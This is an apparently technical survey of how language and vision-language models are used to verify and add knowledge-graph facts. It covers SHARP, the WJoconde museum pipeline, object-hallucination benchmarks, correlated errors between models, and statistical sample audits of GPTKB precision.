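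Those scores mean the model accepted about 264 of the 337 true triples (78%) and 64 of the 114 false ones (56%). After only the first stage of training, it accepted about 69% of the true triples and 46% of the false ones. The second stage thus raised the average score mostly by making the model accept more triples, both true and false, not by making it better at finding errors.

### Combining graph and text

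*Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SHARP that uses both the graph and outside text. Its verifier is Qwen3-Max, a large commercial model from 2025. Three of the verifier's five tools look up definitions, neighbouring facts and paths of up to three links in Wikidata, and the other two search Wikipedia and the web. The model first reads three similar examples from a collection of 200 worked investigations and writes a plan. It then uses one tool at a time, for up to ten steps.

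In one worked investigation, the model checks the triple (Elon Musk, CEO, Tesla). It first looks up Musk and the meaning of "CEO". It then finds a path in the graph that identifies Musk as an employee of Tesla, which fits the claim but doesn't prove it. A web search finds pages that call him the CEO, and the model accepts the triple.

The researchers took true triples from Freebase and Wikidata and made false ones by replacing an entity with another of the same type. They removed any that turned out to be true, which makes their labels better than those of T-REx. Each test set had 500 true and 500 false triples, and they averaged the results over three sets per graph.

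| Version | Accuracy, Freebase triples | Accuracy, Wikidata triples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, memory only | 76.6% | 74.5% |
| SHARP | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| Without the worked investigations | 81.0% | 86.8% |
| Without the plan | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| Without the graph tools | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| Without Wikipedia and the web | 75.7% | 80.5% |

Outside text made a large difference. Without it, SHARP did slightly worse on the Freebase triples than the same model did from memory. SHARP also beat, with three different models, a single-pass check that had access to the same sources, so access to more evidence doesn't explain the whole gain. But SHARP made many more model calls, which may explain some of its advantage.

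The main baseline for triple checking is less certain. Ma and colleagues list KGValidator at 83.0% on the Freebase triples, the same figure that Boylan and colleagues reported in 2024 for 150 triples from a different version of the data. The two systems may therefore not have judged the same triples.

From memory, Qwen3-Max accepted only 53% of the true Wikidata triples and about 4% of the false ones, whereas GPT-3.5 tended to accept nearly everything. With SHARP, Qwen3-Max accepted 89% of the true triples and about 2% of the false ones, so most of the improvement came from finding support for obscure facts it would otherwise have rejected.

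Each check cost 0.6 to 1.1 cents, which is cheap compared with a human check but roughly 30 to 60 times the cost of generating a triple in GPTKB 2.0. The reported time of under two seconds per triple is an average with 50 checks running at once, so a single check takes much longer.

Text can also help graph-based checks by supplying facts the graph lacks. In *No Need to Be a Know-It-All*, Qudus, Pokharel and colleagues extract facts from articles and add them to the graph before looking for paths. In their example, the graph lacks the marriage of Edith and Otto Frank, and a Wikipedia article supplies it. Adding facts this way raised the area under the curve for path-based checks by up to 0.24. The added facts can be wrong, so a pipeline should keep them separate from the facts it has accepted.

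### Artificial errors and real ones

The best results for SHARP and AgentKGV come from tests that resemble FactBench more than DBpedia, so they may not contradict FactCheck's pessimistic findings. The shares of true and false triples that each system accepts are calculated from its published scores. The last column applies these shares to the earlier example of 18 new facts and 10 errors, where accepting everything gives a precision of 64%.

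| System and test | Errors | True triples accepted | False triples accepted | Precision in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP, Wikidata | Artificial | 89% | 2% | 99% |
| SHARP, Freebase | Artificial | 83% | 8% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 with search, FactBench | Artificial | 93% | 13% | 93% |
| Llama 3 70B, BioRED-Verify | Artificial | 44% | 6% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 with search, DBpedia | Real | 69% | 36% | 78% |
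| AgentKGV, Korean company graph | Real | 78% | 56% | 72% |

Weaker models can't explain the whole gap. Gemma 2 used the same kind of search on FactBench and DBpedia, and AgentKGV's average score fell from about 0.87 on T-REx to 0.61 on the Korean graph. Artificial errors are probably easier because a random swap often produces a claim that nobody would make. One of SHARP's test triples lists a plant genus as the parent group of Kemp's thicket rat, an African rodent. Both are biological groups, so the swap satisfies the type rule, but a model can reject the triple without finding evidence about the rat. Real errors are more likely to resemble the truth, since they often come from misreading a document about the right entity.

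The tests differ in other ways too. DBpedia has far more relations than FactBench, and the Korean test changed the language, the subject matter and the search engine. Gemma 2 also rejected more true triples on DBpedia, which the type of error can't explain. The labels may also contribute, because FactCheck judges DBpedia's facts by a version of the graph from October 2015, so a current web page could contradict a triple that was true then. Real errors are also hard to label. When Jwa and colleagues had GPT-5 relabel their suspected errors, the estimated share of wrong facts in Freebase rose from 1.7% to 4.2%.

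Neither AgentKGV nor SHARP has results on FactCheck's DBpedia triples, which would be the most direct comparison. SHARP with a strong model might do much better there than Gemma 2 did. The true triples in all these tests come from existing graphs or published abstracts, so somebody had already written them down. New facts about obscure entities may have much less written about them.

### Why the checks fail

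Missing evidence was the most common cause of SHARP's errors on Freebase triples, accounting for 37 of 128 errors in one test set. FactCheck's program found no documents for some triples, and 13% of the pages it found had no readable text. Its models made fewer errors on widely known facts. Photographs and museum records add another difficulty, because a painting may show things that nobody has described in writing.

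Sometimes the search finds pages about the wrong entity. KGValidator searches Wikidata for the subject's name and takes the first result. For a triple about the director of the film *Munich*, the first result could well be the city, and the passages would contain nothing about a director. Picking the wrong entity was SHARP's most common error on Wikidata triples, accounting for 14 of 63 errors. A pipeline that has already matched the entity can reduce this risk by adding the entity's description to the query.

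Vague relations cause errors even when the right page is available. For example, the medical graph UMLS contains the triple (age group, performs, social behavior), and it's hard to imagine a web page that would confirm or refute it. GPT-4 was right on only 57% to 64% of the UMLS triples, and outside evidence made little difference.

A relation can also be clear but have a broader or narrower meaning than the one the verifier uses. One of SHARP's test triples links the American football player Dat Nguyen to "Texas A&M Aggies football, 1930–1939". SHARP rejected it because Nguyen was born in 1975. The rejection counts as an error because the triple is labeled "true", perhaps because the dates were never meant to be part of the claim. A reader without that context would also reject the triple.

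The most serious problem for finding new facts is treating a failed search as evidence that the triple is false. On the Korean graph, the Qwen2.5 version that searched only once accepted about 26% of the true triples and 22% of the false ones, and scored lower than the same model did from memory. The scoring rule counted a missing verdict as "false", which may have made this worse. In its investigations of the thicket rat and of Nguyen, SHARP rejected the triple after a final web search returned nothing. The test counted the first rejection as right and the second as wrong.

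When a search finds no evidence for a claim, the evidence often exists but the search missed it. *Hybrid Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a system that searches DBpedia first, then the web if DBpedia has too little information. The system often found valid evidence for claims labelled "not enough information" in FEVER, a well-known test, and expert annotators confirmed this.

A checker can also find support in a passage that contains none. In one of Adam and Kliegr's examples, GPT-4 was given a paragraph that never mentions phosphorescence and asked whether it supports the statement that bioluminescence differs from phosphorescence. GPT-4 wrote that the paragraph didn't mention phosphorescence, explained the difference from what it had learned in training, and labeled the statement supported. The statement is true, but the paragraph doesn't establish it. Ma and colleagues audited 100 of SHARP's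 correct verdicts and found that the recorded evidence supported only 84 of them. If a pipeline stores such a passage as the source of a fact, later readers won't find the fact there.

Allowing the verifier to answer "not enough evidence" would help with both mistakes, and Ma and colleagues recommend sending such cases to a person. But models don't use that answer reliably. Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026), in *ClaimDB*, tested 30 models on claims about large databases and found that both open and commercial models struggled to recognise when there wasn't enough data to judge a claim. SHARP has no such option. After ten steps, the model must choose "correct" or "incorrect", even though the final prompt includes a note that missing evidence doesn't necessarily make a triple wrong. SHARP took an average of 9.8 steps on Freebase triples, which suggests that many of its verdicts were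 forced.

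## A full pipeline for museum images and texts

Documents don't mention everything in a painting, so a check on what it depicts has to use the image. Zhang and colleagues built a museum pipeline that does this and had people judge the results. Their May 2026 study uses older models, Llama 2 7B (a small open-weight language model from 2023) and BLIP (from 2022).

The WJoconde graph takes its name from Joconde, the French Ministry of Culture's database of about 600,000 works. It contains Wikidata's information about the works that Wikidata links to Joconde. The experiment used a smaller version with 7,749 entities and 19,122 triples, limited to entities that have both an English description and an image. The descriptions came from Wikipedia and a French government heritage site, and the images from Wikimedia Commons, the image library that Wikipedia uses.

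### How the pipeline selects new facts

Llama takes the text about a work as input, and BLIP takes the image. Each model's prompt explains what a knowledge graph is, gives the model a role and requests short answers under headings such as "creator", "depicts" and "genre". If a program can't parse an answer, the pipeline prompts the model once more with stricter instructions. Training both models for the task brought no major improvement.

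The next step removes known entities and synonyms. The program uses Word2Vec, a 2013 method for producing word embeddings, to score each answer's similarity to entities already in the graph. An answer counts as new if its highest score is below 0.4. The researchers chose this threshold because it kept synonyms out best in a test on 200 predictions. The program also compares the two models' answers with each other so that the same object doesn't enter twice.

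Finally, BLIP checks Llama's proposals against the image by answering questions such as whether it shows a collar. Only objects that BLIP confirms go into the graph. Together, the two models produced 6,431 different answers, of which 4,394 remained at the end.

The paper prints the similarity scores for its Manet example:

| Model's answer | Most similar entry | Similarity | Result at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
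| Édouard Manet's wife, Suzanne Manet | Suzanne Manet | 0.787 | Discarded |
| Curtains | curtain | 0.525 | Discarded |
| The woman's dress | dress | 0.418 | Discarded |
| Their son, Leon Manet | Suzanne Manet | 0.413 | Discarded |
| A sofa | sitting | 0.231 | Kept |
| The belt and collar | gaze towards the viewer | 0.213 | Kept |

Only the decision about Léon, who shares his mother's surname, is wrong. A threshold of 0.415 would have gotten all six right, but only because a real duplicate (the dress) happened to score 0.005 higher than Léon. Setting a threshold to keep synonyms out prevents false splits, but the paper doesn't measure false merges. The later steps discarded 2,037 answers, some of which may have been new entities like Léon. A language model given a shortlist of entries would probably do better here than Word2Vec.

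### Testing the models on known facts

To test the models' reliability, the researchers gave them the same texts and images and asked whether entities already in the graph belonged to the works the graph links them to. Llama confirmed 72.2% of these facts and BLIP 84.8%. Together they confirmed 90.2%, which the researchers took as evidence of high credibility.

The graph already records every fact in this test, so the expected answer is always "yes", and a program that said "yes" to everything without looking at the image would score 100%. The F1 scores confirm that the test had no false statements for the models to accept. The two models together have a recall of 0.902 and an F1 of 0.948. Since F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, their precision must be 1, as it is for each model separately.

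How good a verifier is depends on the share of true candidates it rejects and the share of errors it accepts. The test measures the first, and if new facts are as easy to recognise as known ones, BLIP will reject about 15% of true candidates. The paper doesn't report the share of errors BLIP accepts. In the printed example, BLIP answers "yes" to all three questions, which are about a sofa, a belt and a collar.

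The combined score also suggests that the models tend to miss the same facts. It is higher than either model's score, so it presumably counts every fact that at least one of them confirmed. If their misses were independent, the share of facts missed by both would be only about 4% (27.8% of 15.2%), but it was 9.8%. One reason may be that some facts, such as the name of a minor figure, are hard to find in both the text and the image.

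### Human judgements

The human evaluation is better evidence, because people could mark a proposal as wrong. Two annotators judged every entity that the models had listed as depicted in 606 artworks. On average, they accepted 86.4% of Llama's entities, 90.5% of BLIP's and 92.0% of those from the two models together. If the 92.0% rate holds for all 4,394 additions, about 350 are wrong.

The paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed or how many entities they judged. It also doesn't compare precision before and after BLIP's check, so the check's effect is unknown. The check may explain why the combined precision is higher than either model's own, but shared mistakes could also explain it. Suppose Llama proposes 86 correct entities and 14 wrong ones, while BLIP proposes 90 correct and 10 wrong. If the correct ones are all different but BLIP's ten errors are also on Llama's list, the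 combined list has 176 correct entities and 14 errors, which gives a precision of 93% without any check.

### How much the graph grew

The paper gives three figures for the growth in entities. The 4,394 additions equal 61.36% of the 7,161 entities that were objects of triples, and 56.7% of all 7,749 entities. The introduction gives 20%, which is closest to the 23% growth in triples, from 19,122 to 23,516. The paper also describes 68.32% of the generated entities as "filtered", but this is the share that the pipeline kept.

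The growth in triples is probably the most meaningful of these figures. The paper counts 4,394 new entities and exactly as many new triples, which would mean each new entity appears in only one triple. But its examples of added entities include "sky", "dog" and "horse", which many paintings depict. They also include "man", "curtain" and "dress", which other examples in the paper show were already in the graph.

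The program probably compared each answer only with the entries for the same painting and then counted every addition as a new entity. But a horse in another painting is a new fact about a known entity. Creating a separate entry for each horse would have filled the graph with duplicates.

### Candlesticks and shields

As with the candlesticks in dim interiors, the models often inferred swords and shields from the type of scene, adding them to chaotic scenes with groups of people and flags or iron objects. The checks missed these too. Zhang and colleagues add that some pictures are too unclear even for people to be certain, though such cases were fairly rare.

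The same thing happens with photographs. *HII-DPO* (2026) calls it "scene-conditioned hallucination". The researchers removed an object that usually belongs in a scene, such as the sink in a kitchen, and asked models to describe the edited image. The models often mentioned the missing object anyway, possibly because kitchens and sinks often appear together in the training data.

A yes-or-no check adds a second problem, because some vision-language models answer "yes" too readily. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, measured this bias in LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open-weight model from 2023. On Winoground, which tests whether a caption fits an image, the model answered "yes" 95% of the time, though "yes" was correct only half the time. On HallusionBench, which includes optical illusions, it answered "yes" 90% of the time,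 though "yes" was correct 42% of the time.

*CAST* (2026) repeats a common explanation, that the questions used to train these models mostly had "yes" as the answer. Chan and colleagues found another contributing factor. In its later layers, the model gives a lot of weight to the fixed text before the image, which leaves less for the image and the question. When they shifted that weight to the image and question, the share of "yes" answers on Winoground fell from 95% to 75%, and the share of question pairs the model got entirely right rose from 7% to 20%.

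They suggest that the model normally relies on a rough impression of the scene. This is enough to recognise a landmark or a type of artwork, and the model had no yes-bias on MME, a test with many questions of that kind. But a rough impression isn't enough to tell whether a table in a dim room has a candlestick on it.

The choice of absent objects therefore makes a large difference to the results of a test. POPE, a widely used test from 2023, asks whether an object is in a photograph and chooses the absent objects in three ways. Accuracy and yes-rates from Chan and colleagues imply that LLaVA-1.5 7B accepted about 9% of absent objects chosen at random and 14% of those chosen because they are common in the dataset. It accepted 26% of those chosen because they fit the scene. (*CAST* gives a somewhat higher figure for the common objects: 274 of 1,500, or 18%.)

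Testing a verifier on randomly chosen objects that are absent from the image makes it look better than it will be in use, because the errors in a real pipeline come from another model's guesses, which mostly fit the scene. Artificial errors in tests of document checks have the same effect.

### Newer vision-language models

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, tested newer models on objects that don't match what the scene suggests. Half of their 2,000 questions are about absent objects that would fit the scene, and the other half are about objects that are present but unexpected. In one example, GPT-5 correctly said there was no car on a baseball field but reported a ball that wasn't there. In a preliminary test with 50 questions, they kept the photographs and changed only the objects they asked about. Four models' F1 scores fell from between 96 and 100 on ordinary POPE questions to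 about 60 on the changed questions.

The next table shows the share of present and absent objects that various models accept. The POPE rows are calculated from Chan and colleagues' figures. The last column applies these rates to the earlier example of 18 new facts and 10 errors, where accepting everything gives a precision of 64%.

| Model | Test and absent objects | Present objects accepted | Absent objects accepted | Precision in the example |
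|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) | POPE, random | 90% | 9% | 95% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) | POPE, fit the scene | 90% | 26% | 86% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B (2024) | ORIC, fit the scene | 82% | 32% | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (2025) | ORIC, fit the scene | 75% | 15% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, with extra training | ORIC, fit the scene | 76% | 10% | 93% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | ORIC, fit the scene | 71% | 11% | 92% |

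The two newest models answer "no" too often on this test, rather than "yes", so they accept fewer absent objects but also miss more than a quarter of the present ones. A pipeline would lose fewer true facts than the table suggests, because ORIC deliberately uses present objects that are hard to recognise.

The extra training for Qwen3-VL used only 600 questions of the same kind. It reduced the share of absent objects that the model accepted as present from 15% to 10%, without making it miss more of the objects that were there. However, the training and test photographs came from the same collection.

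An object detector is not necessarily a safer verifier, even though it has to mark where an object is. On the ORIC questions, the detector Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro accepted 45% of the absent objects, more than any other model in the table. Another detector, OWLv2, accepted 19%.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more recent commercial models in *DO-Bench*. They generated 124 scenes that each contained one unexpected object, and erased one object that would normally be there. Some prompts also pushed the model toward the wrong answer, for example by first stating that the object was definitely not in the image.

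| Model | Precision of "yes" | Recall of present objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 92% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 48% | 38% |

The object was present in 60% of the questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right 60% of the time. LLaVA's "yes" answers were right less often than that. The commercial models did far better, even under pressure, though their figures are approximate because the published precision and recall aren't quite consistent with the published share of "yes" answers. A pipeline like the one for WJoconde would probably make fewer errors with one of these commercial models than with BLIP. It's uncertain how many fewer, because the tests use photographs or generated scenes, and none includes BLIP or focuses on paintings.

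### When the verifier shares the proposer's mistakes

Part of the WJoconde design guards against shared mistakes. Llama processes text and BLIP processes images, so when BLIP confirms one of Llama's proposals, two separate sources support it. BLIP's own proposals lack this safeguard. According to the paper, the models validate each other's output, but it describes only BLIP checking Llama. If BLIP proposes a candlestick based on a painting, asking BLIP about the same painting again adds hardly any evidence. Llama could do little to check the proposal, because a text that doesn't mention a candlestick neither confirms nor rules one out.

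Using a different model for the check has limited benefit because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When a model judged a weaker model's answers, it overestimated their accuracy because it accepted mistakes it would have made itself.

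*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. It proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same mistakes. A pipeline could do the same, but it would first need a set of labelled errors to show which mistakes its models share.

Vision-language models share errors too. *DASH* (2025) collected images that led both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL to report an absent object, and had people confirm that the object was absent. It then tested three other open models that had played no part in choosing the images. These models correctly said "no" to 96% of absent objects on POPE but only 49% on the new images. GPT-4o mini did better on the new images, at 77%.

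Shared errors can make a check much less useful. Suppose four of the ten errors in the earlier example are objects that fit the scene, like the candlestick, and the verifier accepts 75% of those but only 10% of the other errors. If it also accepts 90% of the 18 new facts, it lets through 16.2 new facts and 3.6 errors, 3 of which are objects that fit the scene, for a precision of 82%. Testing the verifier on random absent objects would have given an error acceptance rate of 10% and an estimated precision of 94%.

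*Teaching a Vision Model to See Like a Human Annotator* (2026), by Microsoft engineers, describes a system with a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 tags catalogue images using fixed lists of values. If the accompanying text names three characters, the model tends to report all three even when only one is visible. The model therefore also marks each character and object as visible or not, and a program deletes those marked as not visible. According to Microsoft, this second step caught the remaining 5% to 10% of cases. But the program relies on the model's marks, so an invented sword stays in the catalogue if the model marks it as visible. The engineers propose measuring precision against human labels but don't report a result. Their published figures measure how closely search queries match the catalogue's descriptions, and that match could improve even if some tags were wrong.

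### How useful are "sky" and "man"?

An addition can be true without being worth storing. Zhang and colleagues sorted the original entities and the added ones into categories:

| Category | Examples of additions | Share of original mentions | Share of additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown (mainly names, periods, symbols and background) | None given | 55.4% | 1.0% |
| Object | chair, sword, book | 9.2% | 22.5% |
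| Nature | sky, trees, clouds | 6.3% | 17.5% |
| Person | man, woman, crowd | 9.7% | 15.6% |
| Clothing | armor, hat, dress | 4.2% | 12.3% |
| Building | arch, castle, wall | 2.1% | 7.7% |
| Colour, material or style | dark background, cloth, portrait | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Scene | cityscape, indoor setting | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Animal | horse, dog, angel | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| Body part | hand, beard, hair | 3.8% | 3.2% |
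| Religious | halo, chalice, crown of thorns | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Action | jousting, battle | 2.8% | 0.8% |

The researchers argue that these additions help people describe and search collections, and that their mix of categories resembles the original one if "unknown" is left out. But "unknown" makes up more than half of the original mentions and includes the names of people in the paintings and the meanings of symbols, which usually come from texts and archives. The pipeline added almost nothing of this kind. BLIP can confirm that a painting shows a woman, but it probably can't identify her from the image as Suzanne Manet.

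Some of the other additions, such as "jousting" and "chalice", are clearly useful to a historian looking for pictures of those things. But "sky" applies to so many landscapes that it would hardly narrow a search, and "man" adds nothing to a painting that the graph already links to Saint George. "Portrait" and "dramatic lighting" arguably don't belong under "depicts", because they describe the picture itself, not something in it.

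Few comparable projects measure the precision of the facts they take from images. For instance, *Are a Thousand Words Better Than a Single Picture?* (Zhang, Zaporojets and colleagues, 2026) turns images into text descriptions of entities and mainly measures the effect on link prediction. It adds no triples. The closest comparison is an older tool on Wikimedia Commons.

Yu and McDonald (2026), in *Computer-Aided Tagging on Wikimedia Commons*, describe how the tool worked. Google's image-recognition service suggested labels for an image, and a program matched them to Wikidata items. A contributor then chose which labels to accept, and the tool saved only those, as "depicts" statements. In 2023, after complaints from the community, a Wikimedia employee rated a random sample of 1,000 saved statements. He rated 86 as good, 180 as acceptable and 734 as bad (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Evaluate 'depicts'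 annotations added via CAT*).

Only 112 of the 1,000 statements were bad because the object wasn't in the image. Judged on that alone, the tool's precision would have been about 89%, close to the 92.0% for WJoconde. Most of the bad statements had other problems. The largest group, 218 statements, labeled scanned documents that probably shouldn't have had a "depicts" statement at all. Another 149 were about incidental details, such as the road surface in a picture of a car. Others were too general or too abstract, such as "happiness", and 18 used a word in the wrong sense, such as the mathematical concept of slope for a picture of a hill.

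A person had accepted each of these statements, including the 112 about absent objects. Human review may miss many errors if reviewers only click on suggestions. The employee estimated that even if filters had removed the scanned documents and abstract labels, 62% of the remaining statements would have been bad. The tool went offline in September 2023.

The ratings depend on what "depicts" is supposed to mean. One contributor found them too harsh and would have counted 425 of the statements as good, including those about incidental details, because they help people find images. Another replied that "depicts" records what an image shows and isn't a general search aid, and suggested a separate "keywords" relation for search. "Sky" is a reasonable addition to a landscape in WJoconde under the first view, but under the second it would belong with the keywords, even though a verifier would be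 right to confirm that the sky is there.

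## Sample audits of databases extracted from language models

Two people could judge the museum pipeline's findings from 606 artworks, but GPTKB 2.0 contains 38.4 million triples, too many to check by hand. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) allow a reviewer 45 seconds to identify an entity and 25 seconds to check each fact about it. At that rate, one person would need about 285,000 hours to check the whole graph, or more than 140 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore check a random sample and use it to estimate the graph's precision.

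### The size of the sampling error

A program picks triples at random, each with an equal chance. A person or a model then searches the web for evidence on each triple and labels it. The share labelled "true" is the estimate of precision.

For GPTKB 2.0, one of the authors labelled 200 triples, and 189 (94.5%) were true. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the usual measure of how much this percentage would vary between samples. Here it is √(0.945 × 0.055/200), or 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) is 91.3% to 97.7%.

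Marchesin and colleagues note that this simple interval is unreliable for proportions. If all 200 triples had been true, its width would have been zero, as if the sample had proved that the graph contained no errors. The Wilson interval corrects for this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 189 out of 200, the interval runs from 90.4% to 96.9%. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) recommends an exact interval when errors are rare, which here gives 90.4% to 97.2%. So about 1.1 million to 3.7 million triples in the graph would probably fail the same check.

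The width of these intervals depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the graph. Halving the width takes about four times as many triples, and a margin of one percentage point would take about 2,000. Estimates for rare labels are especially uncertain. The annotator found four false triples out of 200, or 2%, with a Wilson interval of 0.8% to 5%. The whole graph could therefore contain anywhere from 300,000 to 1.9 million false triples.

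Confidence intervals also assume that the labels are right. A second author labelled 100 of the 200 triples and rated 90% of them true, and the two authors agreed on 90 of the 100. Chance could account for most of this agreement, because nearly all the labels were "true". Two people who assigned that label at random, one 94.5% of the time and the other 90%, would agree on about 85 of the 100.

Checking triples scattered across a graph is slow because the reviewer has to identify a new entity almost every time. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes a faster design in which entities with more triples are more likely to be sampled, and the reviewer checks a few triples for each sampled entity. The estimate is still unbiased, but facts about one entity tend to be right or wrong together, so the confidence interval has to account for that.

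### Using model predictions to guide the sample

A model could judge every triple, which would remove the sampling error but introduce the model's own mistakes. Suppose a share μ of the triples is true, and the model accepts a share a of the true ones and b of the false ones. Counting its verdicts then gives an estimate of

μa + (1 − μ)b.

Marchesin and colleagues tested this with four open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 that answered from memory. On FactCheck's DBpedia set, where 85% of the triples are true, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 52% of the true triples and 18% of the false ones, which put the estimated share of true triples at 47%. On NELL, a set of sports facts of which 91% are true, Llama 3.1 8B produced a close estimate of 88%, but only because it accepted 57% of the false triples, which offset the true ones it rejected. GPT-4o did little better than the open models.

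If a and b were known, the formula could be solved for μ to correct the estimate. But finding them requires human labels, which the researchers found were better used to check samples from the graph directly. All four models vote on every triple, and a program averages the votes for each entity and sorts the entities into up to ten groups by that average. People check a random sample from each group, and the final estimate weights each group's result by its share of the graph's triples. The models' votes affect only the grouping, so bad votes waste labeling effort but don't bias the estimate.

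Grouping triples before sampling reduces the random variation in the accuracy estimate. Suppose 80% of a graph's triples are in a group that is 98% true and the other 20% are in a group that is 60% true, so that 90.4% are true overall. A simple random sample might contain too many triples from the worse group. Fixing each group's share of the sample in advance prevents this, and the audit reaches the same margin of error with 27% fewer triples. If both groups were equally accurate, grouping would not reduce the number of triples needed.

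The table shows the average number of triples people had to check to get a margin of error of five percentage points. The comparison is with the design that picks entities first, which takes less work. This version of FactBench has more false triples than the one used in the tests of document checks.

| Set | True triples | Without groups | With groups | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL | 91% | 116 | 54 | 54% |
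| DBpedia | 85% | 224 | 195 | 13% |
| FactBench | 28% | 252 | 200 | 20% |

Perfect grouping would have required only 46 triples for DBpedia, so the models' votes predicted its real errors poorly. For graphs of 20 million triples, the researchers had the four models judge 50,000 triples each, for a total of $34, and trained small models to imitate them on the rest. This saved 8% to 15% of reviewers' time, though the errors in those graphs were artificial.

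Model predictions can also help decide which facts people should correct. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this for facts that models had extracted from documents, not from memory. They show that better confidence scores have limited value when the review queue is already good. If people can review k facts and a share q of the facts in their queue is wrong, a perfect score could help them find at most k(1 − q) more errors, as long as the graph has at least k errors. GPT-4.1 extracted 8,440 facts that the researchers could check, and 5,850 were wrong. With time to review a fifth of them (1,688) and a queue in which 90% were wrong, reviewers would find only 169 more errors even with a perfect score.

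Correcting an entity can repair every fact that uses it, so one rule is to start by reviewing entities that are likely to be wrong and appear in many facts. In graphs built from many documents, however, adding these reviews left 3 to 4 percentage points more of the errors in place than reviewing only single facts. The rule overestimates how many facts a correction will repair, because a fact stays wrong if its relation is also wrong. Suppose one fact has a 60% chance of having both the wrong entity and the wrong relation, while another has a 40% chance of having only the wrong entity. The rule picks the entity in the first fact, even though correcting that entity would not repair the fact.

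The program fills a queue like this with facts that look suspicious, so the share of errors in the queue is not an estimate for the whole graph. An audit still needs a separate random sample to estimate that.

### GPT-3 and Wikidata in 2023

Veseli and colleagues based their confidence thresholds on the probability that GPT-3 assigned to the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer. For each relation, they sorted GPT-3's answers about known facts from highest to lowest probability and took the longest list from the top that met their target precision. For native languages, they could keep 70% of the answers at 90% precision, but only 22% at 95%.

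A 2023 study projected that GPT-3 could add 27 million statements to Wikidata at 90% precision, for about $168,000, based on the share of missing values for which the model was confident enough. The 90% is an average weighted by volume, so it mostly reflects three relations about languages, which supply 96% of the statements.

| Relation | Statements GPT-3 could add | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language a work is written in | 18.2 million | 92% |
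| Languages a person speaks | 4.1 million | 92% |
| Native language | 3.9 million | 82% |
| The other 13 relations together | 1.1 million | 79% |

Accuracy for single relations ranged from 14% to 100%, with an unweighted average of 74% across the 16 relations. The 90% figure is the right one for importing all 27 million statements, but 74% is closer to how well GPT-3 completes a typical relation. Even the 74% covers only the 16 relations that worked best out of 41.

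The weighting also makes the estimate less certain. The 800 manually checked predictions probably included 50 for each relation. If so, the estimated accuracy of two thirds of the projected statements depends on 50 judgements about the language of works, with a Wilson interval of 81% to 97%. The overall estimate would then have a margin of error of about five percentage points, compared with two for 800 predictions drawn at random from the 27 million.

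Veseli and colleagues hired annotators online to rate each prediction as correct, likely, unknown, implausible or false. They counted "likely" as true and "unknown" as false, but don't report how many predictions were rated only "likely". The distinction could matter a lot for languages, because they suspect that GPT-3 often predicted a person's native language from the name. One of its new predictions was that Albrecht von Quadt speaks German. An annotator who found nothing about his languages might well rate that "likely" from his name alone, which is no better evidence than GPT-3 had.

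Giving GPT-3 a snippet from the top Google result reduced the share of facts it could supply at 90% precision for six of seven relations, and the share for the seventh stayed at zero. For native languages it fell from 70% to zero, and for citizenship from 24% to 4%. The researchers attribute this to misleading snippets, which did more harm by making GPT-3 confident in wrong answers than helpful snippets did good. At 90% precision, each confident mistake needs nine correct answers to offset it. For example, when they asked about the citizenship of Luis Alfredo López, who is from Honduras, the snippet was about a truck driver in California with nearly the same name, and GPT-3 answered "Mexico".

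They also tried to make GPT-3 more cautious by adding examples with the answer "Don't know" to the prompt. At 95% precision, this raised the share for native languages from 22% to 56%. But at 90% precision, it lowered the share for spoken languages from 47% to 4%. A threshold or prompt that works for one relation therefore needs to be tested again before it is used for another.

### Three versions of GPTKB

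GPTKB 2.0 is the third graph in its series, and the published accuracy has risen steeply with each version. The first graph came from GPT-4o mini (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*), the second from GPT-4.1 (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *GPTKB v1.5*), and version 2.0 from GPT-5.1.

| Graph | Judge | Triples checked | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
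|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Model | 1,000 | 31% | 61% | 1% | 7% |
| v1.5 | Model | 1,000 | 75.5% | 5.0% | not used | 19.5% |
| v1.5 | People | 100 | 75% | 11% undecided | not used | 14% |
| 2.0 | Model | 1,000 | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 2.0 | People | 200 | 94.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

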